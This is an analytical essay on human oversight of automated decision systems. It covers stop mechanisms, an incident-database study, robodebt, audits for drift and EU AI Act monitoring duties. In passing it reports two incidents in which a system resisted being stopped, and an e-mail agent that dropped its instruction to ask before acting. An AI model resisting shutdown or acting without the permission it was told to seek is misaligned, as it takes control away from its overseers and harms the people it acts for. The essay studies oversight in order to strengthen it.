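Other overseers have the authority to stop a system but have incentives not to use it. Staff in Australia's robodebt scheme were formally responsible for reviewing the automated debt notices, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without a proper review. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff lacked fitting intentions, though the people who set the targets were largely at fault. Similarly, the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing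 their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, though only 13 people took part in those interviews.

Airline pilots often continue a landing they should abandon, even with training, clear authority and a rule telling them to stop. Pilots call an approach unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway. Airlines generally require them to break off an unstable approach and go around, but the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety body, has found that crews do so only about 3% of the time.

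Pilots are flying the aircraft rather than watching an AI system, and the figure may be low partly because they consider the criteria too strict. But their incentives resemble the benefits official's. A pilot who ignores the rule usually lands safely, while one who follows it causes an immediate delay. Similarly, if the official stops the system and finds nothing wrong, everyone will see the backlog, but if she lets a faulty system run, she may not learn for months about the people it wrongly refuses.

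### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, cited earlier, covers far more cases in less detail. It found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. To explain why, Perez also examined whether anybody could have stopped it.

Perez started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the remaining 1,400 without access to the other's answers. Perez left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

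In 80% of the remaining incidents, the models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance, especially since most incidents involved no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, so the answers on feasibility are much less certain. Perez settled the disagreements using a procedure he had set beforehand, and personally decided those that involved physical harm or agentic systems.

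| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority for it | 506 |
| A stop was conceivable, but the technology for it was missing | 126 |

The 340 incidents in which a stop was available but nobody used it come closest to a failure by an overseer. In another 241 incidents somebody stopped the system, so people used an available stop in about 41% of the 581 incidents where they could have. Available stops include legal powers as well as switches. The categories do not separate people who never noticed the problem from people who noticed but did not act.

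In the largest group, no overseer had the power to act. Perez's example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but the courts that heard the challenges did not halt it, and no other institution existed to review or suspend it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because the car's cameras could not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

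The full figures cover other harms besides the economic and physical ones compared earlier, as well as the system's degree of autonomy. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision.

| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
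| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row is weak evidence about the AI agents that now write software or manage e-mail, because only 6 of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology for a stop were software agents. Another 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often than others, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines pose greater risks. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped.

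The study cannot measure how often overseers fail, because its database contains only reported harms and near misses. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems develop faults and overseers stop 900 of them before anyone is hurt. If nobody reports those 900, and overseers stop 20 of the other 100 after some harm has occurred, the database will show a stop rate of 20% when the true rate is 92%. Perez acknowledges this bias and notes that the database also over-represents recent and visible incidents, such as deepfakes.

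His definitions affect the results too. He counted no stop if a company withdrew a product after the harm was complete, so the 972 incidents include many that were over before anybody could have intervened. He also classified deepfakes and similar content under lack of legal authority, although reliable screening is not technically feasible either. Giving more weight to the technical obstacle would move many incidents from one group to the other. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed 5.

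The main pattern also appears in the incidents that both models agreed on from the start, so it seems safe to conclude that many of the systems behind reported harms have nobody with clear authority to stop them. The exact split between legal and technical gaps is less certain.

### Drills, automatic triggers and tests

A defender of human oversight could reply that most of these overseers had poor tools and working conditions, and that a better-designed job would produce better results. This has some support, as Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors. But they also report that training overseers, or showing them how confident the system is in each output, has had inconsistent effects.

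One proposal is to plant errors and see whether the overseer reacts. The benefits office could show its official a fake rise in refusals, or run made-up claims through a copy of the system so that no real claimant is harmed. Regular drills would give her something to find in an otherwise uneventful job, and would show whether her managers backed her when she ordered a stop. They would also give her the feedback that the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment lacked. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes that experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

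There is little evidence that drills work as a remedy, and their results are easy to misread. An official who caught all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to about 14% of such faults in the long run, at 95% confidence. She may also watch more closely when she expects a drill, and the office can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of. The office should also count how often she stops a healthy system, because someone who stopped it every day would catch every fault.

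With an automatic trigger, the overseer doesn't have to notice the fault. The system halts first and then calls a person, who decides whether to restart it. The Tempe crash provides fairly good evidence for such triggers. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

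That simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard car of the same model also avoided hitting the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together, and gradually removed the one-second pause.

The benefits office could use a daily limit on refusals as a trigger. Suppose the system normally refuses 30% of its 2,000 daily claims, or 600 a day. If that number varies only by chance, its standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is √(2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 20. A fault that adds 60 wrong refusals a day raises the average to 660. Refusals would exceed a limit of 650 on about two thirds of faulty days, so the system would run for a day and a half on average before halting. About 90 people would receive wrong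 refusals, compared with 2,160 in the earlier example of a 36-day delay.

With the same limit, a system with no fault would halt about once every four or five months. Real claims also vary with the season and the economy, so the office would have to accept more false alarms or set a higher limit. The trigger would miss a fault that underpaid people without refusing them. And if most alarms were false, the official might begin to restart the system without checking for a fault, so she would still need time to investigate and the authority to keep the system off.

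With a narrower trigger, the system hands a person only the cases in which its answer is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. The system acts on the answer if the set contains only one, and a person chooses if it contains several. In experiments on certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person could choose only from that set. The method helps with doubtful individual cases, but a person would still have to watch for a fault that made the system give wrong answers with high confidence.

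Organisations could also test the whole arrangement before relying on it, as Ben Green demanded in his review of 41 oversight policies. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe trials in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and choose the right decisions to override. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different screens or shift lengths. Using a checklist instead would be much cheaper but would reveal less.

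These are proposals, and the paper contains no results. Such trials require expertise in psychology and experimental methods, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Even a perfect score would not reduce the benefits system's 40 ordinary errors a day. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and running a trial where the checklist gives no clear answer. They do not say how often an organisation should repeat the trial, or whether every software update or change of staff should require a new one.

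## The argument that interruption is too little oversight

Suppose the invented benefits office had an overseer who stopped the system as soon as any malfunction began and never stopped it without cause. The faulty update that affected 2,160 people over 36 days would then have affected almost nobody. But the system would still make its normal 40 wrong decisions a day. Over 250 working days, those errors would affect 10,000 people, more than four times as many as the faulty update did.

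She can't correct any of these decisions or explain them, so something is still missing. The argument that a stop is too little oversight has four premises:

1. Human oversight serves several ends: correcting single errors, protecting the person affected, giving reasons, keeping somebody answerable, and keeping the system to its purpose.
2. An interruption acts on the whole process, and only by ending it.
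3. An interruption therefore serves few of those ends.
4. The organisation that uses the system owes people the other ends as well.

If all four premises are true, stopping a system is not enough oversight on its own. The premises about what an interruption can do and what people are owed need the most revision.

### What people are there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes lawmakers for often requiring a person in an automated process without deciding what that person is for. It describes nine roles, which can overlap. The table applies them to the benefits office and its perfect overseer.

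| Role | What the person contributes | What the overseer's stop contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes a wrong, unsuitable or biased decision | Prevents more errors from a fault, but corrects none |
| Resilience | Takes over or halts the system in a breakdown | The halt, though other staff must handle the claims |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a decision | Nothing |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person | Nothing |
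| Accountability | Answers for the result | She answers for stopping or not stopping |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risks | A visible safeguard |
| Friction | Slows the process down | A complete halt, then full speed again |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | One job |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | Nothing |

Stopping a system is part of the resilience role. Under the definition Crootof and colleagues use, a person is "in the loop" only if they can intervene in an individual decision, so an official who can only stop the system would not be in the loop.

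Four of the five goals in the argument come from this list. The fifth, keeping the system to its purpose, is not a separate role on the list, although correcting bias comes close, since a result can fit the data and still conflict with a society's values. The argument leaves out the list's other roles because claimants have no obvious right to them. For example, an office does not wrong anyone by having no symbolic overseer.

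Dignity is the most disputed end. On a strong view, a decision becomes more humane just because a person takes part. On a weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the person matters because of what they do, such as listening to a claimant's circumstances. Protecting the person affected then largely means correcting errors and giving reasons, so dignity is no longer a separate end and four of the five remain. This doesn't weaken the argument, which requires only that there are some ends a stop can't serve.

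In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) support the same premise by connecting oversight with fairness in three ways: people may correct bias and errors, answer for the outcome, and bring empathy to the decision. For instance, a teacher who learns that a failing student has an undiagnosed learning disability can extend a deadline, where a fixed rule would penalise the student. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims.

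The software company could object that oversight under Article 14 aims only to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But those rights include protection from discrimination, and a biased system can discriminate without malfunctioning. Even so, the premise is more convincing as a claim about what people are owed than as a reading of Article 14.

We can also replace the perfect overseer with a perfect fault detector that halts the system automatically. Claimants would lose nothing. Whatever they might want from a *human* overseer, such as a reason for a decision or a second look at an unusual case, must therefore be something other than stopping malfunctions.

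### Robodebt, a system that worked as designed

Australia's robodebt scheme is the hardest real case for anyone who relies on stopping malfunctions, because the system did what its designers intended. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight, a method officials called income averaging.

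Averaging gives wrong results when earnings are uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She is entitled to the full A$600 in each of her 13 fortnights without work. But her A$26,000 of income averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, and at that income she would be entitled to only A$150. The software therefore calculates, with no error in its arithmetic, that she owes 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 when she owes nothing.

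People who appeared to have been overpaid had to send evidence explaining the difference. If they didn't, the government treated the difference as a debt and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a class action in the Federal Court of Australia, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged income. It had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

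The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the debt notices went out without human oversight. But even our perfect overseer would have let the scheme run for more than four years if she stopped only malfunctions. An automatic trigger that looked for unusual results would probably have missed the problem too, because the method was wrong from the start and its wrong results would have looked normal.

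If we counted an unlawful result as a malfunction, she would have stopped the scheme on its first day. But she would then have to judge the policy as well as watch the software, which is the job of a human in command. She would need legal advice and enough authority to oppose ministers who expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Some people in government did know of the legal problem. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement, quotes the findings of a public inquiry. In late 2014 the social services department's own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

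#### What ended the scheme

People could seek review of their individual debts throughout the scheme, and some won. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the government kept using the method for everybody else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that several inquiries by oversight agencies also failed to end the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the inquiry that Beach quotes, reported in 2023 that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it.

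In November 2019, while a test case over a single debt was before the courts, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The class action began the same month. In 2020 the government settled it and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Robodebt therefore counts against a simple version of the argument. Correcting individual errors was not enough, because hundreds of thousands of other people still had the same error. Somebody needed to stop the whole practice, but for four years the people who could do so did not. The scheme shows that stopping a system only when it malfunctions is too little oversight, but also that stopping it on other grounds can be very valuable.

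Repairing the harm took far longer than ending the scheme. By the 2021 settlement the government had refunded A$707.9 million, and it agreed to pay another A$112 million, including legal costs. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. That claim never went to trial, but Beach approved up to A$475 million in further compensation in June 2026. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

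Some of the harm cannot be repaired. The new settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a robodebt contributed to the death.

Robodebt is an imperfect example for a discussion of AI because it was not technically an AI system, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out. Its flaw was a simple rule that anyone could have checked on paper. A similar flaw in a machine-learning system might take longer to find because there is no written rule to read.

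### Stops that hold back one kind of case

People can stop part of a system, so the premise that an interruption can only end the whole process is false. Perez describes "soft" stops that take away an AI agent's permissions or access to tools while the agent keeps running. The end of robodebt was also a narrow stop, since the government gave up debts based solely on averaging and could go on recovering others.

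Narrow stops can even deal with ordinary errors if those errors cluster. Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 2,000 daily claims come from people with irregular incomes, and these claims account for 24 of the 40 daily errors. The office could hold back these 200 and let the system decide the other 1,800.

| | Whole system stopped for a day | Irregular incomes held back |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions prevented | 40 | 24 |
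| Correct decisions delayed | 1,960 | 176 |
| Correct decisions delayed per error prevented | 49 | About 7 |
| Wrong decisions that still go out | 0 | 16 |

The narrow stop is a much better trade-off, and the office could keep it in place permanently. But officials would then have to decide the 200 claims, which at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours a day, or the time of just over four officials. The office would have brought back a human in the loop for these claimants, and it is those officials who would correct the errors.

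The office could narrow the stop until it held back one doubtful claim at a time, as in the EDPS's proposal that a welfare system pass unclear cases to a person. A stop that narrow is hard to distinguish from an override. It also requires a person, or some part of the software, to know which claim is doubtful, and the official with a single button doesn't know that.

A better premise would be that an interruption can hold back a decision but not make one. This is true of both broad and narrow stops, and it is enough to support the argument. A claimant whose case is on hold has been spared a wrong refusal, but she still hasn't received any money, a decision or an explanation.

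### Rights to review and explanation in other laws

The overseer doesn't have to supply everything that people are owed. Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, including those used for public benefits but not those used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

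An explanation under Article 86 might show a claimant that the system had mistaken a single payment for a monthly income. The benefits office's ordinary caseworkers could provide it, so the article does not require the official who can stop the system to know anything about the claim. But the claimant needs more than an explanation to change the refusal, either an appeal or human intervention of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR provides for some automated decisions.

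In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto treat oversight, intervention and review as separate tasks that EU laws distribute differently. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, an online platform may remove a post automatically but must involve qualified staff if the user complains. Schwemer and Koivisto suggest that common definitions of the three tasks would help, and question whether a later review can repair the harm done by an automated removal.

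The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also focused mostly on safeguards other than the overseer. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, that government departments explain the process in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body have the power to audit automated systems. The lawyer quoted by IDM took the report's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop, but none of these recommendations requires a person to approve each decision.

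The conclusion that interruption is too little oversight is right if it means that a stop gives people too little protection when no other safeguard exists. But it does not yet follow that the *overseer* must always have more than a stop, because appeals and explanations might provide the rest of the protection.

How well appeals correct errors depends on how many people appeal. Suppose that 25 of the office's 40 daily errors leave claimants with too little, and that one in five of these people appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, the office corrects 5 errors and leaves 20 people underpaid. Claimants are unlikely to appeal against the other 15 errors, which are overpayments, though they may later have to repay the money.

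Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues describe how it sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check. If they did not reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated findings were wrong. A right to object would have been of little use to someone who didn't know about the accusation. With an error rate that high, the agency needed to stop the system and also trace everyone the system had accused.

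### Whether more human oversight would help

Even if people are owed the other ends too, as the last premise holds, Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight gives a reason to doubt that the overseer needs a larger role. Green argues that these policies rely on people for checks that the evidence suggests they cannot perform well. A person's presence then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and the agency using it has less reason to fix it or give it up.

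His objection applies to a stop button at least as much as to fuller oversight. A button is cheap, easy to show to an inspector and compatible with almost any system. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in automated processes already fill a stand-in role, in which their presence shows that something has been done, whether or not it works.

The Michigan figures are some evidence that Green is too pessimistic about human review. When a person reviewed the fraud findings, 44% were wrong, compared with 93% without a reviewer. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the reviewers. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that review was useless, or that it was good enough. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

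Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify that choice and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The plan would then need democratic review and approval. If the agency could not show that its overseers were effective, it could not cite their presence to defend the system.

That seems a better response to robodebt than a more attentive overseer, because the mistake was in the design. But Cabinet did approve robodebt, based on a proposal that did not mention averaging. An approval process would have to prevent such omissions. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals of this kind include any legal advice on whether they require a change in the law, which would have shown ministers the lawyers' doubts.

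Claimants still have a right to a correct decision even if human reviewers are unreliable. But Green's findings undermine the inference that, because people are owed a correction, the overseer must provide it. Better software, a second automated check or an appeal tribunal might do so more reliably. Giving reasons and being answerable for decisions are harder to hand over to software, because somebody has to take responsibility for the explanation and accept the consequences if it is wrong.

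Perez, by contrast, argues that human oversight is the wrong starting point for a law on stopping, because it puts a person at the point where people are weakest. He notes that a stop is narrower than oversight because it is a fail-safe for when ordinary safeguards have failed. It is also broader, because the safest stop may be automatic. In some aircraft, for example, certified software can take control away from the pilots to keep the plane within safe limits.

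This is convincing for halts that have to be fast and have a measurable trigger, such as Knight Capital's unused trading limit. Such a halt would not have helped with robodebt, where no sensor could have detected that the method was unlawful. And if the best stop involves no person, having one hardly counts as *human* oversight. Perez's view therefore fits the argument better than it first appears to. He wants well-designed stops for their own sake, not as a replacement for reasons or appeals.

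### Who takes the blame

Giving someone a stop button can also make accountability worse. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, along with the people who designed, bought or approved it.

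Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system, and nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

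The benefits official could end up in a similar position. If a newspaper reported the 10,000 wrong decisions a year, the director could truthfully say that the system was under human oversight and that the official had the power to stop it. But the official could have prevented those errors only by leaving the system off for good, which nobody had authorised her to do.

Like Sterz and colleagues, Crootof and colleagues tie a person's responsibility to power and knowledge. The perfect overseer has power over malfunctions and knows about them, so it would be fair to hold her responsible for them. She has neither power over nor knowledge of the system's normal error rate or the rules it applies, so somebody else should answer for those. The EDPS likewise warns organisations against adding a person to deflect accountability.

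Some legal scholars want to change who is liable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that the causes are often outside the control of the person in the loop, and recommends that the law assign responsibility accordingly instead of looking for a scapegoat. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shape an AI product long before anyone uses it.

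The blame argument is a good reason not to make a stop button the only safeguard, but it doesn't show that overseers are better off without one. An official who sees harm and can't stop it may be blamed too. A written statement of what she is expected to detect, and who is responsible for everything else, would protect her better than taking the button away.

### An insulin pump, a trading system and benefit decisions

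How much a stop leaves undone varies greatly between systems. For example, when the user of an automatic insulin pump switches off the automatic dosing, the pump returns to a fixed rate set by her doctor. The pump can be compared with a firm's automated share trading and with the benefits office, assuming that each has an overseer who never misses a malfunction.

| End | Insulin pump | Automated trading | Benefit decisions |
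|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a single error | The user can often respond herself, for example by eating sugar | The firm can often reverse a bad trade at a loss | Somebody has to reopen the claim |
| Protecting the person affected | The user controls the switch | The firm mostly risks its own money | The claimant has no switch |
| Giving reasons | The user mainly needs a clear warning | The firm rarely owes other traders a reason | The office owes the claimant a reason |
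| Keeping somebody answerable | The manufacturer answers for defects | The firm answers to regulators and investors | The office answers for its decisions and rules |
| Keeping to the purpose | The user notices if her treatment isn't working | A profitable system may still break market rules | A lawful purpose may turn into an unlawful method |

Stopping the system comes closest to being enough oversight in the case of the pump. The person harmed by a wrong dose is also the one who notices its effects and can switch to the fixed rate, and she has no dispute that requires a hearing. But much of this depends on the safe fallback and on her being awake and well enough to act. For a small child, or for an adult asleep with dangerously low blood sugar, the pump needs an automatic limit and an alarm that reaches someone else. The manufacturer also has to investigate the fault, since other people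 may use the same model.

In trading, a fast stop combined with limits set in advance can deal with most malfunctions. The firm accepts that some trades will lose money, so ordinary errors don't call for individual correction, and a trader on the other side of a deal has no claim to an explanation. But a stop used only for malfunctions doesn't prevent harm that the system causes while serving the firm's purpose. If software learned to make money by manipulating prices, it would be working very well from the firm's point of view, and an overseer watching for malfunctions would leave it on while outsiders bore the loss. Regulators therefore need rules and records as well as a stop. Crootof and colleagues also mention the possibility of requiring human approval of individual trades, which would deliberately slow high-frequency trading and remove much of the system's advantage.

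For benefit decisions, being able to stop an automated system can't be enough, however well someone uses that power. The official who controls the system doesn't go without money when a claim is wrongly refused, and may never learn of the error. The claimant usually can't take her case to another office. Because the state is making the decision, it owes her a lawful rule and a reason she can challenge. These points apply whether or not the software is malfunctioning.

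The office could meet these obligations without going back to a human check on all 2,000 claims. Caseworkers could decide claims of the kinds where errors cluster, explain refusals and reopen disputed ones. They could also re-examine a random sample of the other claims to find errors that nobody has appealed. Someone senior enough to end the scheme would have to check regularly whether its rules were lawful and its error rate acceptable. The official could keep her stop button and do none of this work herself, as long as the office assigned it to somebody else.

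## How a system's behaviour changes after release, and what its developer must do

Even if the invented benefits office divides up this work well, its plan depends on how the system behaved at the start, and that behaviour can change. Suppose the share of wrong decisions rises from 2% to 5%. The software company may have released a faulty update, the claims may have changed, or another firm may have altered a model that the software relies on. The cause affects who can notice the rise and who must respond to it.

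### Five kinds of change

Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour or accuracy after release. Behaviour can also change overnight, when somebody installs a new version.

| What changes | Who can see it most easily | Who may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The cases coming in | The deployer, whose staff deal with the claimants | The developer, unless the deployer shares its data |
| The system, as it learns from new data | The developer, if it keeps testing the system | The deployer, since there is no new version to announce |
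| The software, when its developer updates it | The developer | The deployer, if the developer explains the update poorly |
| A general-purpose model underneath, when another firm updates it | The firm that supplies the model | The developer and the deployer |
| An agent's behaviour within one long task | Anyone who reads the log of its actions | Anyone who sees only the result |

A change in the cases can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. In the earlier example, people with irregular incomes made 200 of the office's 2,000 daily claims, and the system got 12% of those wrong but only 0.9% of the others. If casual work spreads and these people make 400 of the 2,000 claims, wrong decisions rise from 40 to about 62 a day. Caseworkers may hear from claimants about the shift to casual work, while the company has no reason to look for a fault.

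Some systems keep learning after release, and the data they learn from may include their own decisions. In the earlier appeals example, 20 underpayments a day went uncorrected. Those underpayments would stay on file as though they were correct, and a system that learned from the files would learn to repeat them. The company can check for this by regularly running the system on a fixed set of claims with known answers.

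The deployer can also change a system's behaviour, and these changes are harder to trace than the developer's updates. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, its accuracy for different demographic groups may shift slightly. The retailer can also lower the cut-off for the shortlist on a settings page that the vendor provides. This changes neither the code nor the training data, and the vendor may never find out.

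An update to a general-purpose model may be the hardest change to trace. Other companies build these models, such as the ones behind chatbots, into their own products. The supplier knows what it has changed but may not know that a benefits system depends on the model. CERRE considers it difficult, if not impossible, for a supplier with many customers to monitor every use. A software company that uses the model knows what its own product is for, but if the supplier keeps the same name for the new version, the company may discover the update only through its own tests.

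Updates can also affect other specialised systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second vendor's system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Nobody has tested the ward system on estimates like these, so it may perform worse even though its own vendor has changed nothing. The hospital is in the best position to notice because it uses both systems.

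An AI agent can go wrong within a single task, as Summer Yue's e-mail agent did when it lost her instruction to ask before acting. Longer tasks make this more likely. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of misunderstanding its task at each step and nothing corrects it, it will go wrong in about 10% of 20-step tasks and 63% of 200-step tasks. CERRE adds that an agent connected to an organisation's systems may start contributing to high-risk work, such as recruitment, that nobody assigned to it.

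### Risk management, logs and feedback loops

The AI Act sets duties for each stage, from planning for changes in a system to reporting the harm they cause. The Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made little difference to what providers and deployers must do about such changes. Articles 9, 12, 15(4), 20, 26(5), 43(4) and 73 and the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23) keep their original wording.

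Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and to review it regularly. The provider has to identify the risks, estimate how serious they are and take measures against them, then reassess them using evidence from the system in use. A company that tested its benefits software once and filed the report would not comply. The article sets no maximum error rate, so the provider has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though an authority may later disagree.

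Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For a benefits system, a useful log would record the software version, the data used and the result of each claim, so that staff could later find everyone affected by a fault. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, which could be too short if a slow drift in the system's behaviour goes unnoticed for a year.

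Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later uses. The software company could, for example, let its system learn only from decisions that a caseworker has checked.

The rule may not cover manual retraining, because the European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". If the company's engineers retrained the software by hand once a year on the same unchecked decisions, the software would pick up the same errors, but the company could argue that Article 15(4) did not apply. The company would still have to deal with the risk under Article 9.

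### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Where relevant, providers must also analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems, which would cover the two systems in CERRE's hospital.

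The provider must write a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template and list what every plan must contain. Since the July amendments, Article 72(3) only requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and the recitals call the template voluntary. The European Union wanted to let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation, but the change also makes it easier to write a thin plan. Article 72 does not specify how many cases to check or how large a rise in errors should cause alarm.

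#### How an audit finds drift

The simplest way to find drift is to check a random sample of decisions every week. Suppose officials at the benefits office re-examine 200 decisions a week. At the normal error rate of 2%, they should find about 4 errors, but the number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2 errors. An alarm set three standard deviations above the normal rate goes off at 10 errors, which is 5% of the sample.

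If the true error rate rises to 5%, the officials have about a 55% chance of finding at least 10 errors in a given week. The average wait for an alarm is then just under two weeks (1 ÷ 0.55). The table compares this with the results for a sample of 50.

| | 200 decisions a week | 50 decisions a week |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected at the normal 2% | 4 | 1 |
| Errors that set off the alarm | 10 or more | 4 or more |
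| Weekly chance of an alarm at a 5% error rate | 55% | 24% |
| Average wait for the alarm | 1.8 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| False alarms at the normal 2% | One every 2.6 years | One every 13 months |
| Staff time at ten minutes a decision | 33 hours a week | 8 hours a week |

The smaller audit takes a quarter of the staff time, but more than twice as many people receive wrong decisions before the alarm. It is also less predictable, with a one in three chance of still having missed the rise after four weeks, compared with about 4% for the larger audit.

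Both audits are poor at finding small changes. The larger audit takes about 12 weeks on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. A running total of each week's excess errors, called a cumulative sum chart, usually detects a small but lasting rise sooner.

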